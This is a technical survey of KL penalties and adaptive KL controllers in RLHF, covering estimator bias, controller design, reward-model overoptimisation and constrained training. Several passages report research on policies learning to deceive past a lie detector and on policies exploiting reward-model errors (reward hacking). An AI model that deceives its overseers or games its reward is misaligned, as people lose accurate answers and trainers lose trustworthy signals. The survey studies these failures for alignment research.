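Large training systems often use one program to generate text quickly and another to calculate gradients. Even with identical weights, the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. If the generation program samples from μ and the training program, whose distribution is π, calculates both log-probabilities, the k1 reading is KL(μ ‖ π_ref) − KL(μ ‖ π). It therefore understates the generated text's divergence from the reference, KL(μ ‖ π_ref), by the mismatch between the programs, KL(μ ‖ π).

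If the code takes the policy's log-probabilities from the generation program and the reference's from the training program, the measured KL is above zero before training begins. A mismatch of 0.001 nats per token would add 10 nats over a 10,000-token response, which equals the entire target if the target is 10 nats. A developer can detect this by measuring the KL before the first update, when it should be zero. The check won't reveal a mismatch between the two programs if the training program supplies both sets of log-probabilities, because the sets are then identical at the start.

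Lambert lists this mismatch among the numerical problems in training models that use tools over many turns. In TMax, a project that trained models to work in a computer terminal, instability increased beyond ten turns and was absent below five. Long interactions and outdated samples may also have contributed, so the result doesn't show how much of the instability came from the mismatch.

Outdated samples cause the same kind of measurement error. In asynchronous training, μ is an earlier version of the policy, so the k1 estimate is only correct for the current policy if the code weights each sample by π/μ. The weight for a whole response is the product of its token ratios. If every ratio is 1.01, a 1,000-token response gets a weight of about 21,000, so a few responses can dominate the batch. Token-level weights are much less noisy, but they don't correct for differences in the preceding text.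 Zhang and Ba's exact sum needs no weight for the token at each position, but the preceding text still comes from the older policy.

The penalty's gradient also needs weights. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* examines which weights each form of penalty requires. Liu and colleagues report that code that uses the KL as a loss commonly omits these weights. PPO code that puts k1 in the reward usually applies them automatically, because PPO already weights the combined reward and penalty.

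An imperfect KL penalty can still stabilize training when samples are out of date. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, a number puzzle, with asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20 and β = 0.005. Training was unstable without a KL penalty, but stable with k1 in the reward or k3 as a loss. It remained unstable with k1 as a loss or k3 in the reward, as it had been with up-to-date samples. None of these four options gives an exactly correct gradient when samples are out of date, so a stable run is not evidence that the KL estimate is accurate.

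## Experiments on holding KL at a target

Most people who have used adaptive KL penalties on language models reported much more about the trained models than about how well the controller held the KL at its target. They wanted to compare reward models, model sizes or training methods, and used the controller to give every run the same KL. To test whether an adaptive β holds the KL at its target, researchers would plot the KL over several training runs, repeat those runs with β fixed, and ideally also try a simpler controller.

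*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, by Hollinsworth and colleagues, is the only language-model study in the table that compares fixed and adaptive penalties and plots the KL for both. The clearest demonstration of an oscillating penalty comes from experiments on simulated robots.

| Study | Model | Quantity held and target | Controller | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
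| Ziegler and colleagues | GPT-2, 124 million and 774 million parameters | KL from a frozen reference: 6, 8 or 10 nats per sequence | Integral, acting on log β | Fixed β, in words only |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Llama 3, 1 to 405 billion; Qwen3, 0.6 to 32 billion | KL from a frozen reference: 0.15, probably nats per token | PID, acting on β | Fixed β, Llama only |
| Zhou | Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | KL from a frozen reference, then from a moving average: 0.15 nats per token | PID-style rule, acting on log β | No safety control |
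| Yang and colleagues | Language models | Entropy: 0.1 nats per token | Proportional–integral | No control; proportional control |
| Stooke and colleagues | Simulated robots | Safety cost: limit of 200 in one task | PID, acting on λ | Integral control |

### Five seeds aiming at 8 nats

Ziegler and colleagues used their controller in an experiment that replaced the human labellers with a classifier trained to recognise positive product reviews. The true reward was the classifier's log-odds that a text is positive, and a simulated labeller always chose the continuation with the highest score. They found that 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices were enough to train a reward model that worked nearly as well as the classifier itself.

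This comparison is fair only if the policies have similar KLs, because a policy that drifts further can collect more reward. In the Gaussian model, the gain in reward is proportional to the square root of the KL. A run that ended at 10 nats per sequence would gain 29% more reward than one that ended at 6, even if both used the same reward model.

Ziegler and colleagues ran five seeds with a KL target of 8 nats and plotted the mean and range of the reward. Their text and tables give the targets but not the KLs that the runs reached, and they describe the spread in KL at fixed β only as "quite different values". For the tasks with human labellers, they write that they adjusted β to obtain 6 and 10 nats, but again give no measured values. The rule that most RLHF libraries copied was therefore published without results showing how closely it tracked the target KL.

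Five seeds would have been enough to show a large effect. Suppose the final KL varied with a standard deviation of 20% at fixed β and 2% with the controller. The ratio of the variances would be 100, and with five runs in each group, a ratio of about 16 is significant at the 1% level. The researchers released code for the 124-million-parameter model, so others could still run this test. They would need to record the KL throughout training, because it could overshoot early and recover by the end of a 2,000-update run.

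The human evaluations also depended on comparing policies at equal KL. Labellers compared policies whose reward models were trained on 5,000 or 20,000 human judgements, and preferred the policy with 5,000 judgements 48% of the time for sentiment and 47% for descriptiveness. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the extra data made little difference. If the controller had let one policy reach a higher KL than the other, the same near-tie could have hidden a real difference between the reward models.

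Equal KLs would not have removed all the variation between runs. A descriptiveness policy trained with 2,500 judgements performed poorly, and the researchers attributed this to randomness in reinforcement learning. The target fixes how far a policy moves from the reference, but two policies at the same distance can have learned quite different things.

### One target for eleven models

Hollinsworth and colleagues studied whether a lie detector can stop preference training from teaching a model to deceive, and they needed comparable KLs across model sizes. Their simulated labellers tend to prefer a lie to the truth when the detector misses the lie, so the policy has more to gain from lying when the detector is less reliable. At a fixed β, the KL varied with model size and detector reliability. They therefore set the same KL target of 0.15 for five Llama models and six Qwen models.

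They chose this value to overlap with the KLs in an earlier study by Cundy and Gleave, and to avoid reward hacking. The value is twice the final KL that Olmo 3's developers reported for their own training. Each run used batches of 512 responses, eight for each of 64 prompts, and lasted about 430 updates. The reference was the fine-tuned model that reinforcement learning started from, so the KL began at zero.

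Hollinsworth and colleagues give the target as a bare number, but their results suggest that it is per token. In one comparison with an 8-billion-parameter model, a language-model judge rated 47% of the reference policy's answers as deceptive and 74% of the trained policy's. Changing the balance between two kinds of answer by that much requires a KL of at least

0.74 log(0.74/0.47) + 0.26 log(0.26/0.53) = 0.15 nats per sequence

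A target of 0.15 for the whole sequence would not allow any other change in the text. This bound is approximate because each rate comes from only 200 answers, but the policies in these experiments also changed their style. For example, nearly all the answers from the smallest Qwen model began with "Unfortunately". A per-token target of 0.15 would allow a KL of about 9 nats over a 60-token answer.

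### What the three gains do

The controller follows the formula of Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, which sets β directly to the sum of proportional, integral and derivative terms. The gains look very unequal, and the next table shows their effects when the KL suddenly rises by 0.01 and stays there.

| Term | Gain | Effect on β |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 5 | Rises by 0.05 at once |
| Integral | 0.01 | Rises by 0.0001 at every update |
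| Derivative, smoothed with a decay of 0.99 | 50 | Rises by 0.005 at once, then fades over about 100 updates |

The proportional term accounts for most of the immediate change in β. Smoothing reduces the immediate effect of the derivative gain a hundredfold, so a derivative gain of 50 has one-tenth of the effect of the proportional gain of 5. When the KL reading is 0.01 above target, this controller raises β by 0.055, which is over 40% of a typical value of 0.13. Ziegler and colleagues' rule would raise β by less than 1% for the same reading, because 0.01 is 6.7% of the target. This controller responds far faster, so it also passes far more measurement noise on to β.

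Hollinsworth and colleagues set negative values of the derivative term to zero only after smoothing it. If they did this before smoothing, random falls in the KL would no longer cancel random rises. With independent measurement errors of 0.01, the derivative term would then add 0.28 to β, twice the typical coefficient, even when the true KL was constant. The researchers also start β at 0.05 and never let it fall below that value, so that the penalty doesn't vanish when the KL dips below its target.

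The integral term is too slow to remove the steady-state error within a run. The proportional term alone produces a β of 0.13 only when the KL is 0.176, which is 17% above the target. The integral term reduces this error with a time constant of 5/0.01, or 500 updates, so after 430 updates the KL would still be about 7% too high.

Even so, a mostly proportional controller makes the runs much more comparable. The proportional term can produce the lowest and highest median β in the 8-billion-parameter runs, 0.09 and 0.20, at KLs of 0.168 and 0.190. These KLs differ by only 13%, compared with a factor of about five at a fixed β. The policies under the most pressure from the reward would settle only slightly further from the reference.

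### Samples that are one update old

To save time, Hollinsworth and colleagues generate the next batch while training continues, so each update uses responses from the policy as it was before the previous update. This small delay matters because the proportional gain is high. At a β of 0.13 and a KL of 0.15, the Gaussian model predicts that raising β by 0.01 eventually lowers the KL by 0.023. At that sensitivity, if the policy adapted at once, the controller's response to an error in the KL, including the immediate part of the derivative term, would move the KL in the opposite direction by almost 13 times the error.

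The loop is stable only because the policy adapts slowly. The model predicts that, with fresh samples, the loop is stable as long as the policy closes less than about 15% of the gap to its new optimum per update. With samples one update old, the limit is about 8%. If the policy closes 5% per update, KL would return smoothly to the target with fresh samples, but the older samples would produce swings that repeat about every seven updates. Each swing is slightly less than half the size of the one before, so the swings could easily be mistaken for noise on a chart of the run.

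The delay may have less effect than this in practice, because the training algorithm partly corrects for outdated samples. But a developer who copied these gains into a system whose samples are four or eight updates old could get a very different result.

### How steady the KL was

Hollinsworth and colleagues write that their design gives "stable KL tracking without oscillation or overshoot". They plot β and the KL over time for one run, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a detector that catches 60% of lies. For the other settings, they plot one KL value per detector reliability, mostly averaged over three seeds, and describe the values as close to 0.15. These values support their claim that the policies moved similar distances, but can't rule out an overshoot earlier in the runs.

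Their summary of β in five 8-billion-parameter runs, all with the same seed, offers another check.

| Lies the detector catches | Median β | Mean β | Largest β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58.5% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 7.76 |
| 69.5% | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 79.8% | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| 90.3% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 98.3% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The published gains and β give an upper bound on the KL. The derivative term is never negative, and neither is the integral term in Stooke and colleagues' formula, so the KL can't have been higher than 0.15 + β/5. Every reading in the last four runs was therefore below 0.25. Some may have been a third or more above the target, but there was no large excursion.

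The run with the least reliable detector was different because its β reached 7.76, which requires a KL reading of about 1.5, ten times the target. One such reading would raise the mean β over 430 updates by only about 0.02, but the mean exceeds the median by 0.10, so β was probably high for several updates. Either the policy briefly moved a long way or something disturbed the measurement. Either way, the controller raised the penalty to 60 times its median value, and the median suggests the penalty later returned to normal. The clipped rule of Ziegler and colleagues would have raised β by 2% at the first such reading.

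This recovery from a disturbance is useful evidence, but it also means that at least one other run overshot, unlike the plotted 70-billion-parameter run. Hollinsworth and colleagues don't compare their controller with a purely proportional or purely integral one, so it is unclear whether the derivative term or its smoothing made any difference.

### The same models with a fixed coefficient

Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the Llama experiments with a fixed β. The KLs then differed widely, but the rate of undetected deception, the outcome they cared about, was almost the same as with the controller at every model size.

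One explanation is that deception requires little divergence. The shift from 47% to 74% deceptive answers can require as little as 0.15 nats per sequence, and a target of 0.15 nats per token allows many times that. The policy could learn to deceive and still have most of the allowed KL left for other changes, so moderate differences in total KL might hardly affect the deception rate. A task on which quality keeps changing with KL would be a harder test.

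The comparison is also small, since only five of the runs in the regression covering all the experiments had a fixed coefficient. The researchers interpret the controller's role in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Their deception rate falls less steeply as the detector improves than it did for Cundy and Gleave, who used a fixed β of 0.1, and they name KL control as one of the two most likely reasons. But their own fixed-β runs suggest that KL control has only a slight effect on deception, which makes their other reason, that they trained the reward model for less time, the better candidate.

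### A corridor for an agent that uses tools

The controller in Pixelis, Zhou's tool-using vision–language model, has the same KL target in both reinforcement learning phases. It measures the KL from the frozen fine-tuned model in the earlier phase and from a moving average of the policy in the later one, in which the model keeps learning from unlabelled test questions.

Zhou reports that the KL stayed below 0.2 nats per token during this online learning, and that without the safety control it rose above 0.4 and accuracy collapsed. This is good evidence that the policy needs some restraint, but it doesn't show that β has to adapt, because the comparison was with no restraint at all rather than with a constant β.

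It is also uncertain whether the drift causes the collapse. In online learning, the model generates several answers to each question and treats the majority answer as correct. If the majority answer is often wrong, training on it both lowers accuracy and raises the KL, so the collapse may come from the wrong answers as much as from the drift.

The corridor from 0.10 to 0.20 is wide enough that a fixed β could also keep the KL inside it. In the Gaussian model the KL is proportional to 1/β², so β could be anywhere from 13% below to 22% above the value that gives a KL of 0.15. A developer might find such a β with one or two trial runs, if conditions didn't change much during training. Staying in the corridor would be stronger evidence for feedback if Zhou had also shown that β had to change substantially to keep the KL there.

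Abstention also helps limit the KL. When the sampled answers disagree too much, Pixelis drops the reward for that question but keeps the KL penalty. If it abstained on 30% of questions, the penalty would be about 1.4 times as strong relative to the reward, with no change in β. Zhou also tested questions on which most of the sampled answers were wrong. The policy drifted under a simple majority vote, but the KL stayed in the corridor when uncertain answers got less weight and the system could abstain. If both versions used the same controller, the difference came from the voting method.

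Zhou also uses the KL target in the main results, comparing Pixelis with other methods at matched per-token KL, computing budget and number of samples. Pixelis achieves an average relative improvement of 4.08% over the untrained 8-billion-parameter model on six benchmarks. But training also shortened the average chain of tool calls from about 6 steps to 3.7. If each step uses a similar number of tokens, the same per-token KL means almost 40% less divergence over the whole response, so methods with equal per-token KL can differ considerably in total divergence.

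Zhou claims that PID control settles faster and overshoots less than proportional control. Testing this requires changing only the controller and keeping the reward, the reference and the voting rule the same, so an experiment that removes the safety control can't test it.

### Changing only the controller

In the off-policy test of EntroPIC, Yang and colleagues tried to hold entropy, rather than KL, at a target. Only the version with integral action succeeded.

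Stooke and colleagues compared controllers for the penalty coefficient on Safety Gym, a set of benchmark tasks for simulated robots. They trained the robots with PPO, the algorithm used in much of RLHF.

In their main example, a four-legged robot has to press buttons while keeping its cost below 200. The cost and the coefficient oscillated throughout training with integral control alone, but with PID control the oscillations died down and the robot largely stayed within the limit. The researchers saw many other problematic runs with integral control, and report that PID control gave better results across Safety Gym and was less sensitive to the choice of settings.

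Unlike in the language-model studies, both runs in this experiment use the same task and cost limit, and the plots show the controlled quantity and the coefficient throughout training.

However, robots and language models have different reasons to avoid oscillation. Stooke and colleagues wanted to prevent hazardous behaviour *during* training, because a real robot that collides with things while it learns can damage itself or its surroundings. A language model that exceeds its KL target for fifty updates during training usually harms nobody. The KL of the version the developer keeps matters more, and the developer can choose a saved checkpoint close to the target.

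Oscillation would still lower the average reward and make runs harder to compare. Suppose a policy's KL alternates between 2 and 10 nats per sequence, with an average of 6. In the Gaussian model, the expected reward is 2.0 standard deviations above the reference at the low point and 4.5 at the high point, for an average of 3.2. A policy that stayed at 6 nats would reach 3.5. The final result would also depend on when training stopped, so two seeds that differed only in the timing of their swings could be mistaken for a better and a worse training method. That would defeat the purpose for which Ziegler and colleagues introduced the controller.

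The policy may also keep behaviour it learned near the KL peak. If it starts exploiting an error in the reward model when the KL is 10 nats, a stronger penalty can bring the KL back to 6 without removing that behaviour, because the policy can undo other changes instead.

### Fixed and adaptive runs at the same KL

The experiments with language models do not show whether an adaptive β produces a better model than a fixed β that ends at the same KL. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the two at different KLs, and Chai reported no KL values. In the original PPO experiments, the adaptive penalty controlled the size of each policy update instead of the total drift.

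A matched comparison is not difficult to set up. A pilot run with a fixed β gives a KL, and the Gaussian rule then suggests a corrected value:

β_new = β_old √(KL/target)

If the pilot uses β = 0.1 and ends at 0.30 nats per token, a target of 0.15 requires a β of about 0.14. A second pilot can correct any remaining error. The researchers would then train several seeds with this β and several with the controller, and compare the two groups on a quality measure that neither was trained on.

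The two groups might perform equally well when the reward model and prompts stay the same throughout training, but Stooke and colleagues give a reason to expect a difference in other cases. The pressure that reward learning puts on the constraint can change as the policy improves. Because each update only partly optimises the policy, even a coefficient that starts at the correct final value may not be the best one during training. A good test would therefore include a disturbance, such as a new reward model or a change of prompts halfway through the run.

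A controller could save computing time even if the final models were equally good. Hollinsworth and colleagues studied eleven models at about five levels of detector reliability, and each of the up to 55 combinations might need its own fixed β to reach the same KL. One pilot run per combination would have roughly doubled the computing time of a single-seed study, and the largest model had 405 billion parameters.

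## Experiments on what a bounded KL does not prevent

Even a controller that held the KL exactly at its target would not stop the policy from changing in harmful ways. Harmful changes and improvements both add to the KL, so the policy can still exploit errors in the *proxy reward*, the score that stands in for the quality people want. Researchers call it *overoptimisation* when the proxy reward rises while true quality falls.

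### What a few nats can buy

Suppose training raises the probability of one type of response from q to p, perhaps because the reward model overrates it. If nothing else changes, the KL in nats per sequence is

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

No other way of reaching p costs less. The table gives the cost for three rare types.

| Probability under the reference | KL to reach 1% | KL to reach 10% | KL to reach 50% | KL to reach 100% |
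|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.01 | 0.37 | 2.76 | 6.91 |
| One in a million | 0.08 | 1.06 | 6.21 | 13.82 |
| One in a billion | 0.15 | 1.75 | 9.67 | 20.72 |

A harmful answer that the reference model gives once in a million times could become 10,000 times as common with a KL of only 0.08 nats, about 1.4% of a 6-nat target. Rarity offers little protection because the KL needed to reach a given probability grows only logarithmically as the reference probability shrinks. If the policy uses all 6 nats on one type of response, it can raise that type's probability from 0.25% to 100%, or from one in a million to about 48%.

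The KL readings would hardly show the smaller changes. With 1,024 responses and a KL of 6 nats, the typical measurement error is 0.11 nats, more than the 0.08 nats that the harmful answer adds. Individual responses wouldn't stand out either. An answer that has become 10,000 times as likely has a log-ratio of 9.2, which is less than one standard deviation (3.5) above the Gaussian model's average of 6.

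The KL target also usually applies to an average over prompts. In the Gaussian model, the KL on a prompt is proportional to the variance of its rewards, so a single β allows the most drift where the rewards vary most. Suppose the rewards on one prompt in ten have three times the usual standard deviation. When the average KL is 6 nats, the KL is 3.3 nats on the ordinary prompts and 30 on the others. If the rewards vary more on those prompts because the reward model is unreliable there, the policy drifts furthest on the prompts with the least reliable rewards.

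### The rise and fall of the gold reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes with KL. They needed far more judgements than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. This *gold* model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels. They then optimised a policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against a proxy and scored its responses with the gold model.

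They optimised with PPO and with *best-of-n* sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n has a KL of log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 responses has a KL of 5.9 nats. A KL target of 6 nats therefore allows quite strong selection.

With d as the square root of the KL, the gain in gold reward followed these curves:

Best-of-n: d (c₁ − c₂ d)

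PPO: d (c₁ − c₂ log d)

The constants c₁ and c₂ differ between best-of-n and PPO and depend on the proxy reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then checked it on new data up to n = 60,000, where the KL is about 10 nats. The PPO curve probably fails near zero KL, where its slope is infinite.

The gain peaks where its derivative is zero, at d = c₁/(2c₂) for best-of-n and d = exp(c₁/c₂ − 1) for PPO. The formulas then give the share of the peak gain that remains at other values of KL.

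| KL relative to the KL at the peak | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 95% | 98% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |

The curves are flat around the peak, so precise tracking has little effect on quality. A PPO policy that ends at twice the best KL loses 8% of the gain, and one that ends 10% above it loses about 0.1%. Choosing the right target matters much more, and that target depends on the reward model. In the PPO experiments, c₁ hardly changed with the proxy's size, while c₂ fell as the proxy grew. If c₁/c₂ were 3, a 10% fall in c₂ would nearly double the KL at the peak. Policy size mattered less, and gold scores peaked at almost the same KL for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

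A KL target also doesn't transfer between methods. PPO used far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, and Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is a poor way to compare optimisation across algorithms. Some changes to a policy increase the KL without affecting the proxy or the gold reward, while a well-aimed change that adds little KL can alter the policy's behaviour substantially.

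Gao and colleagues attribute most of the eventual fall in the gold score to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise with the same variance as that reward, the gold reward would keep rising, half as fast as the proxy.

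### What the KL penalty added

Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments without a KL penalty. In one experiment, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size, trying several penalty coefficients. The gold score depended only on the KL the policy had reached. A larger coefficient made the gold score level off earlier, with the same effect as stopping an unpenalised run early.

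At the same KL, a policy trained with a penalty had a higher proxy score than one trained without it, but no measurable advantage in gold score. This matters for adaptive control because a controller that holds the KL at its target for a long time lets the policy keep raising its proxy score at that KL, possibly without improving its gold score.

The experiment used only one policy size and one reward model size, and Gao and colleagues warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. If the result holds more widely, a developer could match the quality of a penalised run by saving checkpoints from an unpenalised run and keeping the one at the desired KL.

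### How the best target depends on the data

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. The PPO curve also fitted the relationship between KL and win rates as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Correcting for response length changed the win rate at a given KL but did not prevent overoptimisation.

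Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the KL budget should depend on the number of human comparisons, M. They assume that true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and that each response is relevant to a fraction f of prompts. They prove that with an average KL of at most K, no policy can gain more than

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2fM)})

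The proof combines two upper bounds on the gain. First, a general inequality relating KL to averages bounds it by K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t, and minimizing over t gives σ√(2K). Second, M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2fM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about the other responses, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of those 2fM, and the expected maximum of that many normal variables is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2fM)).

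A larger KL budget therefore stops helping once K reaches about log(1 + 2fM). With f = 1%, this is 6.4 nats for 30,000 comparisons and 8.7 nats for 300,000. Each tenfold increase in data justifies only about 2.3 more nats, so a developer who doubled the KL target after doubling the data would raise it far too much.

In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, for proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold gain fitted a straight line in √(log M) with an R² of 0.992 (R² is the share of the variation that a fit explains). A line in log M fitted almost as well (0.990), but lines in √M (0.803) and M (0.571) did much worse. This is good evidence that more data brings slowly diminishing gains in the height of the peak, but the recommended budget also depends on the KL at which the peak occurs.

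Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy. Their theory explains why the gain in true reward levels off, but not why it falls. Their lower bound uses a proxy equal to the expected true reward given the data, and optimising such a proxy never lowers true reward on average. The fall requires a reward model that gives high scores to responses poorly covered by its training data.

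Retraining the reward model on fresh responses can delay the fall in gold reward. Gao and colleagues calculate that if c₁ and c₂ stay the same in every round and d adds up across rounds, k rounds add c₂ d log k to the gold reward. The peak then comes at k² times the KL, and the gain there is k times as large. In practice the benefit seems to shrink with each round. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports this pattern in work by Wolf and colleagues, where repeated retraining still slowed overoptimisation.

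### When a tiny KL allows an enormous reward

The damage a rare response can do also depends on how wrong its score can be. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso write the proxy reward as the true utility plus an error. They call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the probability of a value above x eventually falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the reference policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed and have a finite mean, then for any reward M and any KL bound ε > 0, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL from the reference policy below ε. Such a policy scales up the probabilities of responses with rewards above a high threshold t until they total c/t, which adds at least about c to the average reward. For example, if c = 10 and the reference policy's chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, the KL is about 0.15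 nats at t = 1,000 and 0.0003 nats at t = 1,000,000, while the average reward rises by at least about 10 in both cases.

| Threshold t | Probability under the reference | Probability under the new policy | KL, nats per sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | One in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | One in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | One in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 |

The average reward rises by at least about 10 in every row, while the KL approaches zero. If the heavy tail comes from the error and true utility has a light tail, the policy's utility approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's. This result doesn't require the error to be independent of utility.

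The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not produce them. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, a style-task run used 2 million continuations. At the reference policy's rate, the run would have had only a 0.2% chance of including a one-in-a-billion response. A policy that drifts gradually towards such responses could produce them sooner.

Kwa and colleagues expect that if a controller holds the KL at a fixed target and the reward is heavy-tailed, the policy would probably end up with little true utility. Once the average reward is high, the policy gains most by making its rare exploits more extreme, even though this means giving up improvements in ordinary responses. Unlike the theorem, this is an informal argument from a toy model.

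They also prove that lowering β makes the optimal policy's utility grow without limit if error and utility are independent, both have light tails, and utility has no upper limit.

The researchers tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normally distributed, as did the Pythia-based model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous but consistent with a light tail. The researchers then searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. If a policy used the best one 1% of the time, its KL would be 13.35 nats, but its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. These two models therefore didn't seem to give the enormous rewards at a small KL that the theorem requires, though larger errors may exist in text that the search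 did not reach.

Light tails did not prevent overoptimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this is because error and utility are related. In one of their examples, utility is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the reward model makes large random errors only on responses with utility between −1 and 1. The errors average zero at every level of utility, yet the highest proxy scores go almost entirely to these mediocre responses. Kwa and colleagues state that utility tends to 0 as selection gets stronger. The calculation gives 1, but either way, extremely strong selection produces nothing better than a moderately good response.

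Clipping or squashing the reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure, because a bounded reward cannot have a heavy tail. But it can distort the goal when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system, which would have no incentive to account for gains or losses beyond the clipping limits.

### Limiting the rewards themselves

Another approach is to limit each reward to the level beyond which it stops being useful. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations using two reward components. One was METEOR, which compares a reply's wording with that of a human reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other automatic measures of vocabulary and diversity as a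 proxy for true quality.

They first trained policies on each component separately, without a KL penalty and with five random seeds. Quality rose and then fell as the component's score increased, and they call the turning point the *proxy point*. METEOR scores ranged only from about 0.18 to 0.23, so an error of 0.02 in the threshold would be 40% of the range. Because the components are correlated, their proxy points change when a policy trains on both, so the researchers fitted a surface to quality as a function of both scores and took its highest point.

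Each component then gets a Lagrange multiplier μ as its weight. If v is the component's current average and θ is its threshold, the update is

μ ← μ + step size × (θ − v)

This is an integral controller like the usual rule for β, but its setpoint is a reward. In one version, training minimises the KL while keeping each reward at or above its threshold. The multipliers cannot fall below zero, so a reward may still rise above its threshold if training on a correlated component pulls it up. Another version holds each reward exactly at its threshold, which allows a negative multiplier to push the reward back down.

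Moskovitz and colleagues compared these methods with PPO that already had an adaptive KL penalty, and reported that the constraints improved evaluation performance. The main drawback is the work needed to find the thresholds. Their first method requires several complete training runs, with regular measurements of true quality, before the constrained run can start. Another method uses less compute because it searches for the thresholds during a single run, but it still needs those measurements. With human judges, each measurement would require a new round of labelling.

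Reward constraints can also suffer from windup. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used the method with a single language-model reward. The original code kept each multiplier between −1 and 1 by applying tanh to an underlying parameter. The multipliers stayed high for too long after the policy had met its constraints, and replacing tanh with clipping solved the problem. The delay occurred because tanh flattens at large inputs. When the parameter reaches 3, the multiplier is 0.995 and its gradient is about 100 times smaller than at zero, so the multiplier takes many updates to come down.

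### Constraints on safety

Similar multipliers can enforce safety limits. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the standard method, in which the KL coefficient β stays fixed while the multipliers change the total reward. The optimum depends on that total divided by β, so a rising multiplier can also increase the KL. *Safe RLHF* (2023) uses the score of a model trained to recognise harm as a cost, with a multiplier λ. It assigns half of the KL penalty to the reward and half to the cost, then divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, so the weight of the KL penalty stays the same as λ changes.

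*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) shows that a policy can learn to meet such a constraint. The policy had to choose between two candidate answers to each prompt, maximising safety while keeping the average helpfulness score above −0.647. Before training, it missed this limit by 0.239. After training, it missed the limit by 0.0006 on the training data and met it on about 7,000 test examples, and its safety score also improved. But both scores came from learned reward models, so if the helpfulness model overrates some answers, the policy can meet the constraint without being helpful enough.

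A policy can satisfy a constraint on average safety and still give a few very bad responses, just as it can with a constraint on average KL. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises multiplier methods for a different kind of averaging, because their guarantees apply to an average over the policies produced during training, while developers deploy a single policy. It replaces the learned multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the expected cost, which is still an average over prompts, exceeds its limit.

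### Bounded KL and forgetting

Limiting KL is better justified as a way to preserve what the model already knows. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning preserved the old abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning when both reached the same level of skill on the new task. The KL between the original and trained models, measured only on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot.

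Their R² of 0.96 comes from a toy problem in which a small network learned to classify clothing images and to tell odd from even handwritten digits, then trained further on the digits alone. R² was 0.71 for the language models, but Lambert quotes only the 0.96.

The toy problem also provided evidence that a larger KL causes more forgetting. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so the data could be labeled correctly in many ways. Supervised training on the correct labels that required the smallest KL caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

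The link seems weaker elsewhere. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between KL and lost performance across its models, methods and datasets (an R² of 0.27 for a linear fit). A larger KL did not always mean more forgetting. The paper estimated KL from only 100 examples, however, and sampling noise weakens a correlation.

Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL(π_ref ‖ π), the opposite direction from the usual RLHF penalty. The two can differ greatly when a policy abandons something the reference does often. Suppose the reference chooses equally between two answers and the policy gives one of them a probability of one in a million. The usual KL is 0.69 nats, and it would stay at 0.69 if the policy dropped that answer completely. The opposite KL is 6.2 nats and has no upper limit. An adaptive controller with a target of 6 nats for the usual KL could allow a great deal of this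 kind of loss, so a developer concerned about forgetting should record both directions.

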